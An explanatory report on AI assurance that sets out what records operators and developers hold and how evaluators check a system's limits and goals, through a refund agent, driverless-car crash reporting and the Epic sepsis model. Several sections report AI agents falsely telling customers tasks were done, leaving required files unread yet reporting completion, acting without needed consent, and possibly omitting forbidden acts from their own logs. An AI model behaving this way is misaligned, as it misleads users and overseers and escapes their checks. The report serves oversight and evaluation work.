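# What AI Operators Must Disclose to Show That a System Stays Within Bounds and Meets Its Goals

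## What an operator has to show, and to whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive taxis, rank job applicants, warn hospital staff of infections and handle customers' complaints. Regulators, auditors, researchers and courts sometimes have to judge how such a system behaves, but they are rarely present when it runs. They rely on records supplied by the organisation behind it and on what they can find elsewhere. This work is called AI assurance, or AI auditing when the checks are formal, and it borrows some methods from financial audit.

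An evaluator usually wants to know whether the system stayed within its boundaries and whether it achieved its objectives. A boundary is a stated limit on what a system may do, where, for whom and with what permissions. An objective is the result the organisation wants from the system, stated so that someone can measure success.

The operator is the organisation that runs the system and holds its operating records. The developer built or trained the system, or the model inside it. An airline that runs a chatbot on another company's model is only an operator, while a robotaxi company may be both. An external evaluator is anyone outside the operator and developer who judges the system. Evaluators differ in what they can demand. A regulator may have a legal right to the files, an auditor gets what the contract provides, and an academic or journalist may have only public pages. *Frontier AI Auditing*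 (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, reserves the word "audit" for a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. It uses "assessment" for any effort to determine a system's properties, however informal. How much confidence an audit deserves depends partly on its scope, its methods and the auditor's access.

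### A refund agent

In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs an AI agent that handles complaints. The agent may refund up to $200 per complaint without approval, and the retailer wants it to resolve 80% of complaints. After three months, the retailer gives an evaluator the agent's operating log, a time-stamped record of its inputs, outputs and actions. The log lists 10,000 refunds, 12 of them over $200.

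The evaluator can answer the boundary question from this log if it is complete. The agent exceeded its limit in 0.12% of refunds, and the evaluator can look up each case. Those twelve entries disprove a claim that the agent never pays more than $200, even if the log is incomplete, but they don't rule out further violations. To rule those out, the evaluator needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the payment processor's list of money sent to customers, and has to check that every payment in each list appears in the other. The wording of the limit also matters. Under a limit of "$200 per refund", an agent could pay one customer $150 three times for the same complaint without exceeding it.

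The agent also marks 92% of complaints as resolved, well above the target, but it is judging its own work. The evaluator phones 200 customers chosen at random from everyone who complained, including those who got no refund. Of these, 150 (75%) confirm that the retailer settled their problem. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 6 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 69% and 81%.

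The calls rule out the 92% figure but not the 80% target, which is just inside the range. With 800 calls and the same share of satisfied customers, the margin of error would shrink to 3 points and the agent would clearly have missed its target. Customers who never pick up add further uncertainty. If the evaluator had drawn 250 names and reached only these 200, the resolved share of the 250 could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Still, the log could not have provided even this rough figure, because it doesn't record whether the customer's problem went away.

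Real companies use similar counts. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory. It also counts an "assumed resolution" when the customer leaves without asking for more help, even if they gave up in frustration. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's user forum, a business customer called bosbeest objected that if a human colleague steps into a chat after Fin's answer, the problem presumably persists. Intercom's staff replied that a colleague's message does not by itself remove the conversation from the count, and corrected an earlier statement that it did. Intercom charges per resolution, so the definition also affects what its customers pay.

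### Why the two questions need different evidence

A system can stay within its bounds and still fail to meet its goals. For example, an agent that refuses every refund never breaks a $200 limit, but it resolves few complaints. An agent can also reach the right result by breaking the rules, and two benchmarks from late 2026 measured how often this happens.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. It graded each run twice, once on the final state of the business records and once on the conversation and actions that led there. In one task, a customer disputes a payment. An agent that files the dispute correctly passes the first check. But under US rules, a bank that requires written confirmation must tell the customer so and give an address, and an agent that leaves this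 out fails the second check. Of 840 runs, 69.3% passed the first check and only 13.8% passed both.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses 47 simulated cases built from the files of real patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended. Fourteen models reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 (28%) they broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission they needed, such as the patient's consent. The breach rate among successful runs was much higher in *CXBench*, at 80%, probably in part because its stricter grading fails a run for any lapse, however minor. An evaluator who looked only at results would have missed all these breaches. Both benchmarks use simulations, and neither gives a rate for systems in service.

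Taking the agent's word for the result is just as risky. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents on simulated tasks. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent told the customer that it had done the job. One agent announced a "refund of $686 processed to your card" that did not exist in the database. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check independently, though Advani warns that isolating the cause would take more such settings. Having other AI models judge the transcripts (the full records of each run) helped little. The best of them scored 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they treated a confident sign-off as a sign of completion.

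The models in Advani's sample date from around the end of 2025, but later work found similar results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents assigned to review a set of files left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. An operator can find errors like these by checking the database or the file-access log. But a database can show only that the money moved, not that the complaint was settled, which is what the retailer in the example wanted.

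Records from the operator's own systems can settle far more about whether a system stays within bounds. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets out the conditions, using the example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. Before anyone can check this claim, the firm has to fix the exact policy and its version, the actions and dates the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The evaluator can then find that the records contradict the claim, support it, or are not enough to decide it.

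The first two verdicts require different amounts of evidence. One authenticated email without an approval contradicts the claim, provided that the list of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the evaluator needs evidence that covers every email in the period, and the agent's own log cannot supply it. Zhao proves this by showing that an agent able to leave a forbidden act out of its log can produce the same log whether or not it committed the act. Digital signatures do not help, because they protect only the entries the agent writes. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. Tamper-evident logging by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

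### What the operator and the developer hold

The records fall into eight kinds, and no single organisation usually holds them all.

| Information | In the refund case | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Written boundaries and objectives | The $200 limit and the 80% target, with dates and definitions | Operator |
| Design and test records | The model's training data; results of trials before launch | Developer, and the operator for its own trials |
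| Operating logs | Every complaint, reply and refund, with the time | Operator |
| Exposure counts | The number of complaints and refunds handled | Operator |
| Outcome data | Whether the customer's problem went away | Customers, and the operator if it asks them |
| Incident reports | A notice that the agent paid a fraudster | Operator, developer or an authority |
| Records of changes | The day the limit rose or a new model version went in | Operator and developer |
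| Records of who decided what | The manager who set the limit; the clerk who approved an exception | Operator |

Exposure means the amount of use over which someone counts events. Twelve overpayments in 10,000 refunds is a much lower rate than 12 in 100. The count of 12 also depends on the last two rows. If the limit was $150 until February, the evaluator has to test January's refunds against $150. If a clerk approved four of the large refunds, the agent may have crossed its limit only eight times. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which discusses licensed bodies that would check AI systems, similarly recommends that each evaluation define the version and components under review, the people who use and run the system, and who has authority over decisions.

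An early official list of what evaluators need came from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. In 2023 it asked the public how to hold AI companies to account and received more than 1,400 comments. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, gives the agency's conclusions. Commenters wanted documentation on eight matters:

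- the problem that the system addresses
- training data, including where it came from
- model development
- testing and verification
- the identification and mitigation of risks
- how far people can interpret the outputs
- safeguards
- performance and limitations

Evaluators often need more than documents. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), a chapter of the same report, adds data, code, the model itself and, frequently, the software needed to run it in its normal setting. Evaluators may also need to know how the company makes decisions about design, testing, release and modification. One commenter wanted operators to record what they deployed, what they had changed since development, and what problems they encountered. Goodman agrees that companies should keep such records while a system is in development or use and for some years afterwards; commenters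 suggested either three years or at least seven.

Goodman also separates an evaluator's job of checking the operator's claims, which suits a yes-or-no finding, from that of measuring the system against criteria the operator did not choose. The second job guards against easy targets. For example, a retailer that sets its refund limit at $5,000 will report very few breaches. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) covers both jobs in its audit questions, including whether the system is fit for purpose where people use it and whether its controls and performance are as claimed.

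The documentation list focuses more on how companies build systems than on the outcomes. It has no separate item for outcome data, which falls under performance if it is included at all. An older Government Accountability Office framework, which Goodman reprints, goes further. Under that framework, federal agencies should define performance measures, monitor the system routinely, and document the results and any corrections.

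The difficulty is partly that neither the developer nor the operator has all the information. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024) gives the example of an employer that buys a hiring tool and cannot tell whether the people in the tool's training data resemble its own applicants. The developer of an image generator may never learn how others adapted it or what harm followed. An evaluator who deals only with the operator will often find the design and test records missing because the operator never had them.

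Operators also withhold information from assurers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists what assurers need, starting with written requirements that capture the boundaries of a system's functionality and use. It reports that assurers often struggle to get such information because clients worry about commercial confidentiality and security, and some have no established practice for recording and storing it. The government asked a consortium of professional and industry bodies to map these needs in detail. That consortium had only just launched in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), so the detailed list was not yet available.

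### Sources outside the two companies

Users and other affected people are the most direct source of information on outcomes, and they also notice when a system falsely reports success. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of failures, classifies 679 cases (10.3%) as ones in which the agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had reported a job complete but left one of 15 files without a working update. Such accounts show that a failure occurs, but they don't reliably show how often, since people with nothing to complain about seldom post. Some affected people cannot report problems at all because they do not know that the decision involved an AI system.

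Business customers see many cases and can compare the supplier's count with their own, as the Intercom customer did. Third parties who were harmed may have evidence that neither the operator nor its users have. If the retailer in the example runs a marketplace and charges refunds back to its sellers, a seller's bank statement will show an overpayment whether or not the agent logged it. Staff who report concerns can tell an evaluator where to look. For example, a clerk may know that logging failed for a week in March, which nobody could learn from the log alone.

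Public records include court files, regulators' complaint registers, incident databases and official lists of AI systems in use. Goodman mentions an international incident database that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was preparing, and an online list of the US government's AI uses. The usefulness of an incident database depends on the reports it receives, and Goodman expects that operators would need incentives or legal duties to contribute. Goodman would also include incidents that caused no harm, reasoning that safety means more than the absence of accidents.

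The evaluator can also run tests. Testing a public system may require no special access, although researchers who collect data this way risk claims for breach of contract or copyright. Deeper tests require access to the model's internals. In the refund case, the evaluator could file 50 invented complaints about a $250 purchase and see whether the agent pays in full. If it does so even once, the software does not strictly enforce the $200 limit. If it never does, the results only show how the agent handled 50 complaints that day. The evaluator still needs the log and the payment processor's list to find out what the agent did in the previous three months.

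## Automated vehicles: crash reports, mileage and withheld video

A driverless taxi must stay within its maker's written limits, and the maker usually promises that it will drive more safely than a person. US regulators have collected records on such cars for more than a decade, mostly from the companies themselves. These records are much more useful for answering some safety questions than others.

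### How a car's boundary is written down

A driverless car's boundary is its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its engineers designed it to drive in. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for these cars. Its 2026 rules for test vehicles, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, mention weather, time of day, traffic and road features as possible parts of the domain.

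The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service, requires a company to describe its domain in its permit application and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The company also lists the conditions that the cars cannot handle reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice or construction zones, and explains how a car responds to them, for example by handing control to a human driver or coming to a controlled stop away from traffic. It gives local authorities a list of every public road the cars will use, with the days and hours.

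The company needs approval before it adds an area or a type of road, changes its hours, drops a listed condition or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. A smaller increase in speed needs no amendment, so an evaluator who wants to know the exact limit on a given day needs the company's change records as well as the permit. A limit on location is easier to check than a limit on fog, because a car's recorded position is either on the approved map or off it, while "fog" needs a definition before anyone can say whether the car should have stopped.

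### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. The current version of its order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies to automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and to "Level 2" driver assistance, which a person must supervise constantly.

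A crash counts if the system was engaged within the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software handed back control at the last moment. The company must also report a collision between two other vehicles if its car allegedly contributed to it, for example by braking, even if the car itself touched nothing.

The company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, any vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an air bag deploys. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle is towed away. Less serious crashes of vehicles with these systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that sum, the company reports a crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. If another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes $600 of damage, the crash is not counted.

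The duty begins when the company has notice of a crash, even if that notice is an unverified news story or customer complaint. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The law firm Sidley judged in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the 2025 version significantly eased some of the earlier duties.

The order does not require companies to report how far their fleets drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. It also does not require a report when a car runs a red light without hitting anyone. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three entries confidential: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its ODD at the time. Only the last entry directly shows whether the car stayed within its bounds. If NHTSA grants the request, the public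 can learn that the car crashed but can't see that entry.

The reports also contain errors. NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the reporting order, some companies had misclassified driver assistance as automated driving, or vice versa. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) add in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that first reports may be incomplete, that several reports may describe one crash, and that companies differ in how much crash information they can obtain. A company whose fleet transmits data continuously will probably learn of more minor bumps than a carmaker that relies on customers to report them.

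### California's reports before and after 2026

For years, California collected mileage only for test vehicles. Each company with a testing permit filed a yearly report of its autonomous miles and its "disengagements", the occasions when the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over. As Lin and colleagues point out, the DMV did not intend the reports to be used to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The figures are hard to compare because companies chose their own routes and cautious test drivers take over more often than bold ones. The reports also excluded simulation, private roads and testing in other states.

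The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, notes that companies with a permit for commercial deployment did not have to send the state disengagement or crash reports, although the DMV received crash data anyway. This exemption came to cover a large amount of driving. All permit holders together drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers aboard.

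In April 2026, California abolished disengagement reports. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new measures to replace them, along with wider crash reporting. Companies now file four kinds of routine report besides crash reports.

| Report | What the company files | What the report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
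| Miles travelled | Autonomous miles for each vehicle, monthly in testing and quarterly in service | Road type, weather and time of day |
| System failures | Time, place and cause of each takeover after a malfunction | Takeovers for other reasons; cars with nobody ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | Where a driverless car got stuck, for how long, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle | Stops from which the car recovers without a human driver |
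| Hard braking | Speed lost, braking rate and the object that triggered the braking | Roads with limits below 35 mph; cars in commercial service |

Companies must report system failures whatever their simulations predict, so they can't omit a takeover because a simulation suggests that the car would have avoided a crash. But the 35 mph threshold excludes many city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving. The change also means that the 2025 and 2027 figures cover different events and aren't directly comparable.

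The immobilisation reports cover stranded cars, which crash data leave out. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of such events only from social media and the news. Even now, a stop counts as an immobilisation only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, so the reports may omit a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then moves off by itself.

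The state also receives the full federal crash report, which it will keep requiring even if NHTSA withdraws its order, and it can ask for video and sensor data. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives the DMV a record that the company did not write. The rules set no penalty for these notices. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

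None of the four routine reports lists the times a car left its ODD. The California DMV can demand details of such exits, including the software version and video, but it first needs a reason to ask, such as a credible report from the public. If a car leaves its approved area and returns without incident, the only record may be in the company's own logs.

### The UN rules on cars in service

A UN forum on vehicle standards approved rules for automated driving in June 2026. The rules, described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), require manufacturers to continuously monitor and report on how their cars perform once they are on the road. Each car must also store safety-relevant data on board so that authorities can examine it. Manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety over the whole life of the vehicle, and the cars must perform at least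 as well as a competent human driver.

These duties exist in two parallel texts with different legal effects. The first is a global technical regulation, which applies in a country only once that country has adopted it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle rules, records that the forum established it on 24 June, with the United States among those voting for it. The second is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The UN Regulation will count as adopted at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

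Work on the reporting duties continues. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to the rules on safety management and in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One amendment would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which could cover an event like San Francisco's power cut.

### Why mileage matters

By June 2026, companies had reported 1,352 crashes of automated vehicles in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the California State Assembly. California's total is about three times Arizona's. Californian roads might be harder for these cars, or the companies might drive three times as far there. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the miles driven in each state.

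Mileage also determines how much a clean record can prove. Suppose that a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of seeing no deaths is then e^(−rn). To find the 95% upper bound, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

If the rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies to any rare event.

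*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than that, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The required mileage grows quickly if anybody dies. After two deaths, the upper bound is about 6.3/n, and the company needs roughly 578 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. The relative margin of error is about 1.96/√k after *k* deaths, so it falls to 20% after 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

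The same rule shows how little a short test can establish. California requires 50,000 test miles at each stage before a company can put a light vehicle into commercial service. If the cars completed those miles without a crash, the upper bound would still be 60 crashes per million miles. Waymo's researchers put the human rate of police-reported crashes at just under 5 per million miles in the cities where its cars drove. A car that crashes twelve times as often as a human driver could have a perfect test record. The state also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

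The calculation assumes that every mile is alike, but companies update their software and move into new areas. Miles driven by an older version on quiet suburban roads are weak evidence of how a new version will perform in a city centre.

### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can compare its injury rate with that of human drivers after much less driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2024), by a team at Waymo, made this comparison using 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The crash data came from Waymo's reports to NHTSA, and the human benchmark came from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas.

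In the version that Waymo released in December 2023, its cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.78 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. For police-reported crashes, the rates were 2.1 and 4.85, a reduction of 57%. Waymo's injury rate is based on only three crashes, so its 95% range is wide, from about 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles, but still well below the human rate.

The benchmark also involves judgement. NHTSA estimates that police never record about a third of injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 1.9 and the gap would be smaller, but Waymo's rate would still be 78% lower.

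*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a later study from the same group, weighted the human benchmark by where Waymo's cars drove, because city centres have more crashes per mile than the surrounding suburbs. It found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million rider-only miles and reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and about 80% fewer with any injury. Human drivers would be expected to cause only one or two deaths over that distance, too few to show whether Waymo's cars were less deadly.

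Critics can fairly object that Waymo is evaluating itself. Its staff chose the outcomes and built the benchmark, and the company holds the mileage records. Outsiders can check the crash reports and the police data, which are largely public. The mileage is harder to verify. The DMV can compare Waymo's published totals with the mileage for each vehicle in California's new reports, but Waymo supplies both numbers.

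Insurance claims provide a partial check, since they come from people who say that a car harmed them or their property. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, compared claims against Waymo with claims recorded by the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. The gap was almost as large when the researchers limited the comparison to newer cars, so the age of Waymo's fleet explains little of it. But Waymo staff helped write this study too, and the company again supplied the mileage. Liability claims also depend partly on who was at fault, so they don't count every injury.

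Together, the studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the cities covered. They don't show that another company's cars are safe, or that Waymo's would do as well in heavy snow.

### Five mismatches and an evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues argue that mistakes in this field often arise when a regulator collects data to monitor companies and other people use it to rank those companies or compare them with human drivers. Even accurate data may not support such comparisons. They name five kinds of mismatch between the data and the claim, and propose an "evaluation contract" to address each in advance.

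| Mismatch | Example from driverless cars | What the contract requires |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Treating few disengagements as proof of safety | A definition of the ability in question, and an outcome that represents it |
| Exposure | Comparing crash totals without mileage | A suitable denominator |
| Domain | Applying results from Phoenix to a snowy city | A statement of the conditions the claim covers |
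| Capture | Comparing a fleet that detects every bump with one that relies on complaints | An account of how events enter the data and who classifies them |
| Governance | Letting the operator choose the benchmark without explaining the choice | Rules on data access, benchmark design, transparency and independence |

Under the contract, the evaluator starts with a claim and works out what data is needed to test it. One such claim is that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The outcome is an injury crash, the exposure is miles without a driver, and the domain is the streets where the cars run. Waymo's studies specify all three and address capture by explaining how the researchers adjusted for crashes missing from police records. Governance is the studies' weakest point, because an outsider cannot reconstruct the mileage from independent records.

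Lin and colleagues would still let operators take part in such studies. Only the operator has the full mileage and the context of each failure, so excluding it would often make a rigorous comparison impossible. They recommend openness about methods, replication by outsiders and controlled access to the data. They also want companies to plan the evaluation before launch, because some information cannot be recovered later. For example, if a company never logged how often remote staff advised its cars, nobody could work out how much of the safety record was due to the software.

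The contract fixes the wording and the evidence before anyone looks at the records, as do Zhao's conditions for claims about an AI agent's permissions. It is still a concept that Lin and colleagues have not tested on a real fleet, and they leave open how well it would transfer to other kinds of AI. It also cannot help if the operator leaves the most important fact out of its reports.

### The Cruise crash

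On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day and showed them video from the car. According to the DMV's suspension order, the footage ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information.

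Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the full video. It then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that staff had meant to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it clearly. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but staff relied on the video to reveal it and did not mention it aloud, and on either account the officials left without learning of it.

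The written reports had the same gap. Cruise had to file a crash report with NHTSA under an earlier version of the Standing General Order, and its first reports described the collision but left out the dragging. Three authorities imposed penalties in 2024:

- The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September, with additional reporting duties.
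- The US Department of Justice announced a $500,000 criminal fine in November. Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of this size. Losing the permits did more damage. Cruise never regained permission to operate driverless cars in California, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

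The car's recording was accurate, unlike the records that some AI agents have falsified. The fault was in what people passed on, and two agencies discovered it by comparing what they knew. Under California's 2026 rules, the DMV can suspend a commercial permit over misleading information in any submission to it, including routine data reports. The DMV can also demand video, but the data recorder it requires in each car only has to preserve the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian after the collision, so an evaluator needs to request footage that continues until the car has stopped for good and rescuers have reached anyone who is hurt.

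## A hospital sepsis predictor: checking goals against patient records

The California DMV depended on Cruise for footage of its crash. A hospital that buys prediction software depends less on the seller, because its own patient records show who fell ill and when. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers used such records to test a sepsis warning tool that hundreds of US hospitals had installed, and found it much less accurate than its developer had reported.

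### What Epic said the tool could do

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve survival, so a tool could save lives by detecting sepsis before doctors suspect it. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model for this purpose in 2018. Epic is the developer, and each hospital that uses the model is an operator.

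The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient about every 15 minutes, using data in the patient's record. The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model is based on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

Epic's documents and related studies put the model's area under the curve (AUC) at 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. At 0.76, the model would rank such a pair correctly about three times in four.

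### The test at Michigan Medicine

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a relevant diagnosis code, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ failure, with the signs appearing within six hours of one another. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 6.6%.

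The AUC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64. At Michigan Medicine's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was 33%.

Many of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged were already receiving care. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays flagged. An alert was most likely to help these 183 patients.

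### How many alerts were correct

An evaluator can work out the share of correct alerts from three percentages. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays and the model caught 33% of those cases, so correct alerts made up about 2.2% of all stays. The model flagged 18.1% of stays in total:

share of alerts correct = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ alert rate = 0.330 × 0.0664 ÷ 0.181 ≈ 0.12

About 12% of alerts were correct, or roughly one in eight. The counts give the same answer:

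| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

If the hospital had flagged patients at random, 6.6% of its alerts would have been correct. The model's alerts were correct nearly twice as often, but staff still had to check about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it.

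To fill in this table, an evaluator needs four counts:

- all hospital stays in the period
- stays in which the patient developed sepsis, under a definition fixed in advance
- stays that the tool flagged before sepsis began
- stays in both of the last two groups

The last count takes the most work, because someone has to match the tool's log to the medical records patient by patient. Without it, an evaluator can learn little about accuracy from the other three. The tool could have flagged all 2,552 of Michigan's sepsis cases or none of them, so anywhere from 0% to 37% of its 6,971 alerts could have been correct. The evaluator also needs the time of each alert and of each patient's first signs of sepsis, because an alert that comes after those signs doesn't predict sepsis.

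### Epic's reply

Epic said that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before they use the model. It also said that Michigan's alert setting was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher setting would give fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed, and it could not have raised the AUC, which covers every possible setting. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic added that its model alerted for 27% fewer patients than a common checklist of inflammation signs. That comparison is useful to a hospital choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that the alerts were right.

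Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably arises because the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. A team member nevertheless said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

Epic also denied that the model was secret, noting that its customers could see the formula and accuracy figures. That access helped hospitals but not outside researchers or patients. Hospitals also have to use that access, and many install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

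### Alerts that follow the doctor

A sepsis tool can look accurate because it detects signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Suppose a doctor becomes worried at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order enters the patient's record, the score rises at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 11:00. A standard evaluation would credit the model with a correct prediction 45 minutes ahead, even though the doctor had ordered treatment before the score rose. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so this could easily happen.

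Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this problem in 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

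| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same patients and model. In the last row, the model did no better than chance, and about as many alerts were correct as would have been if the hospital had picked patients at random.

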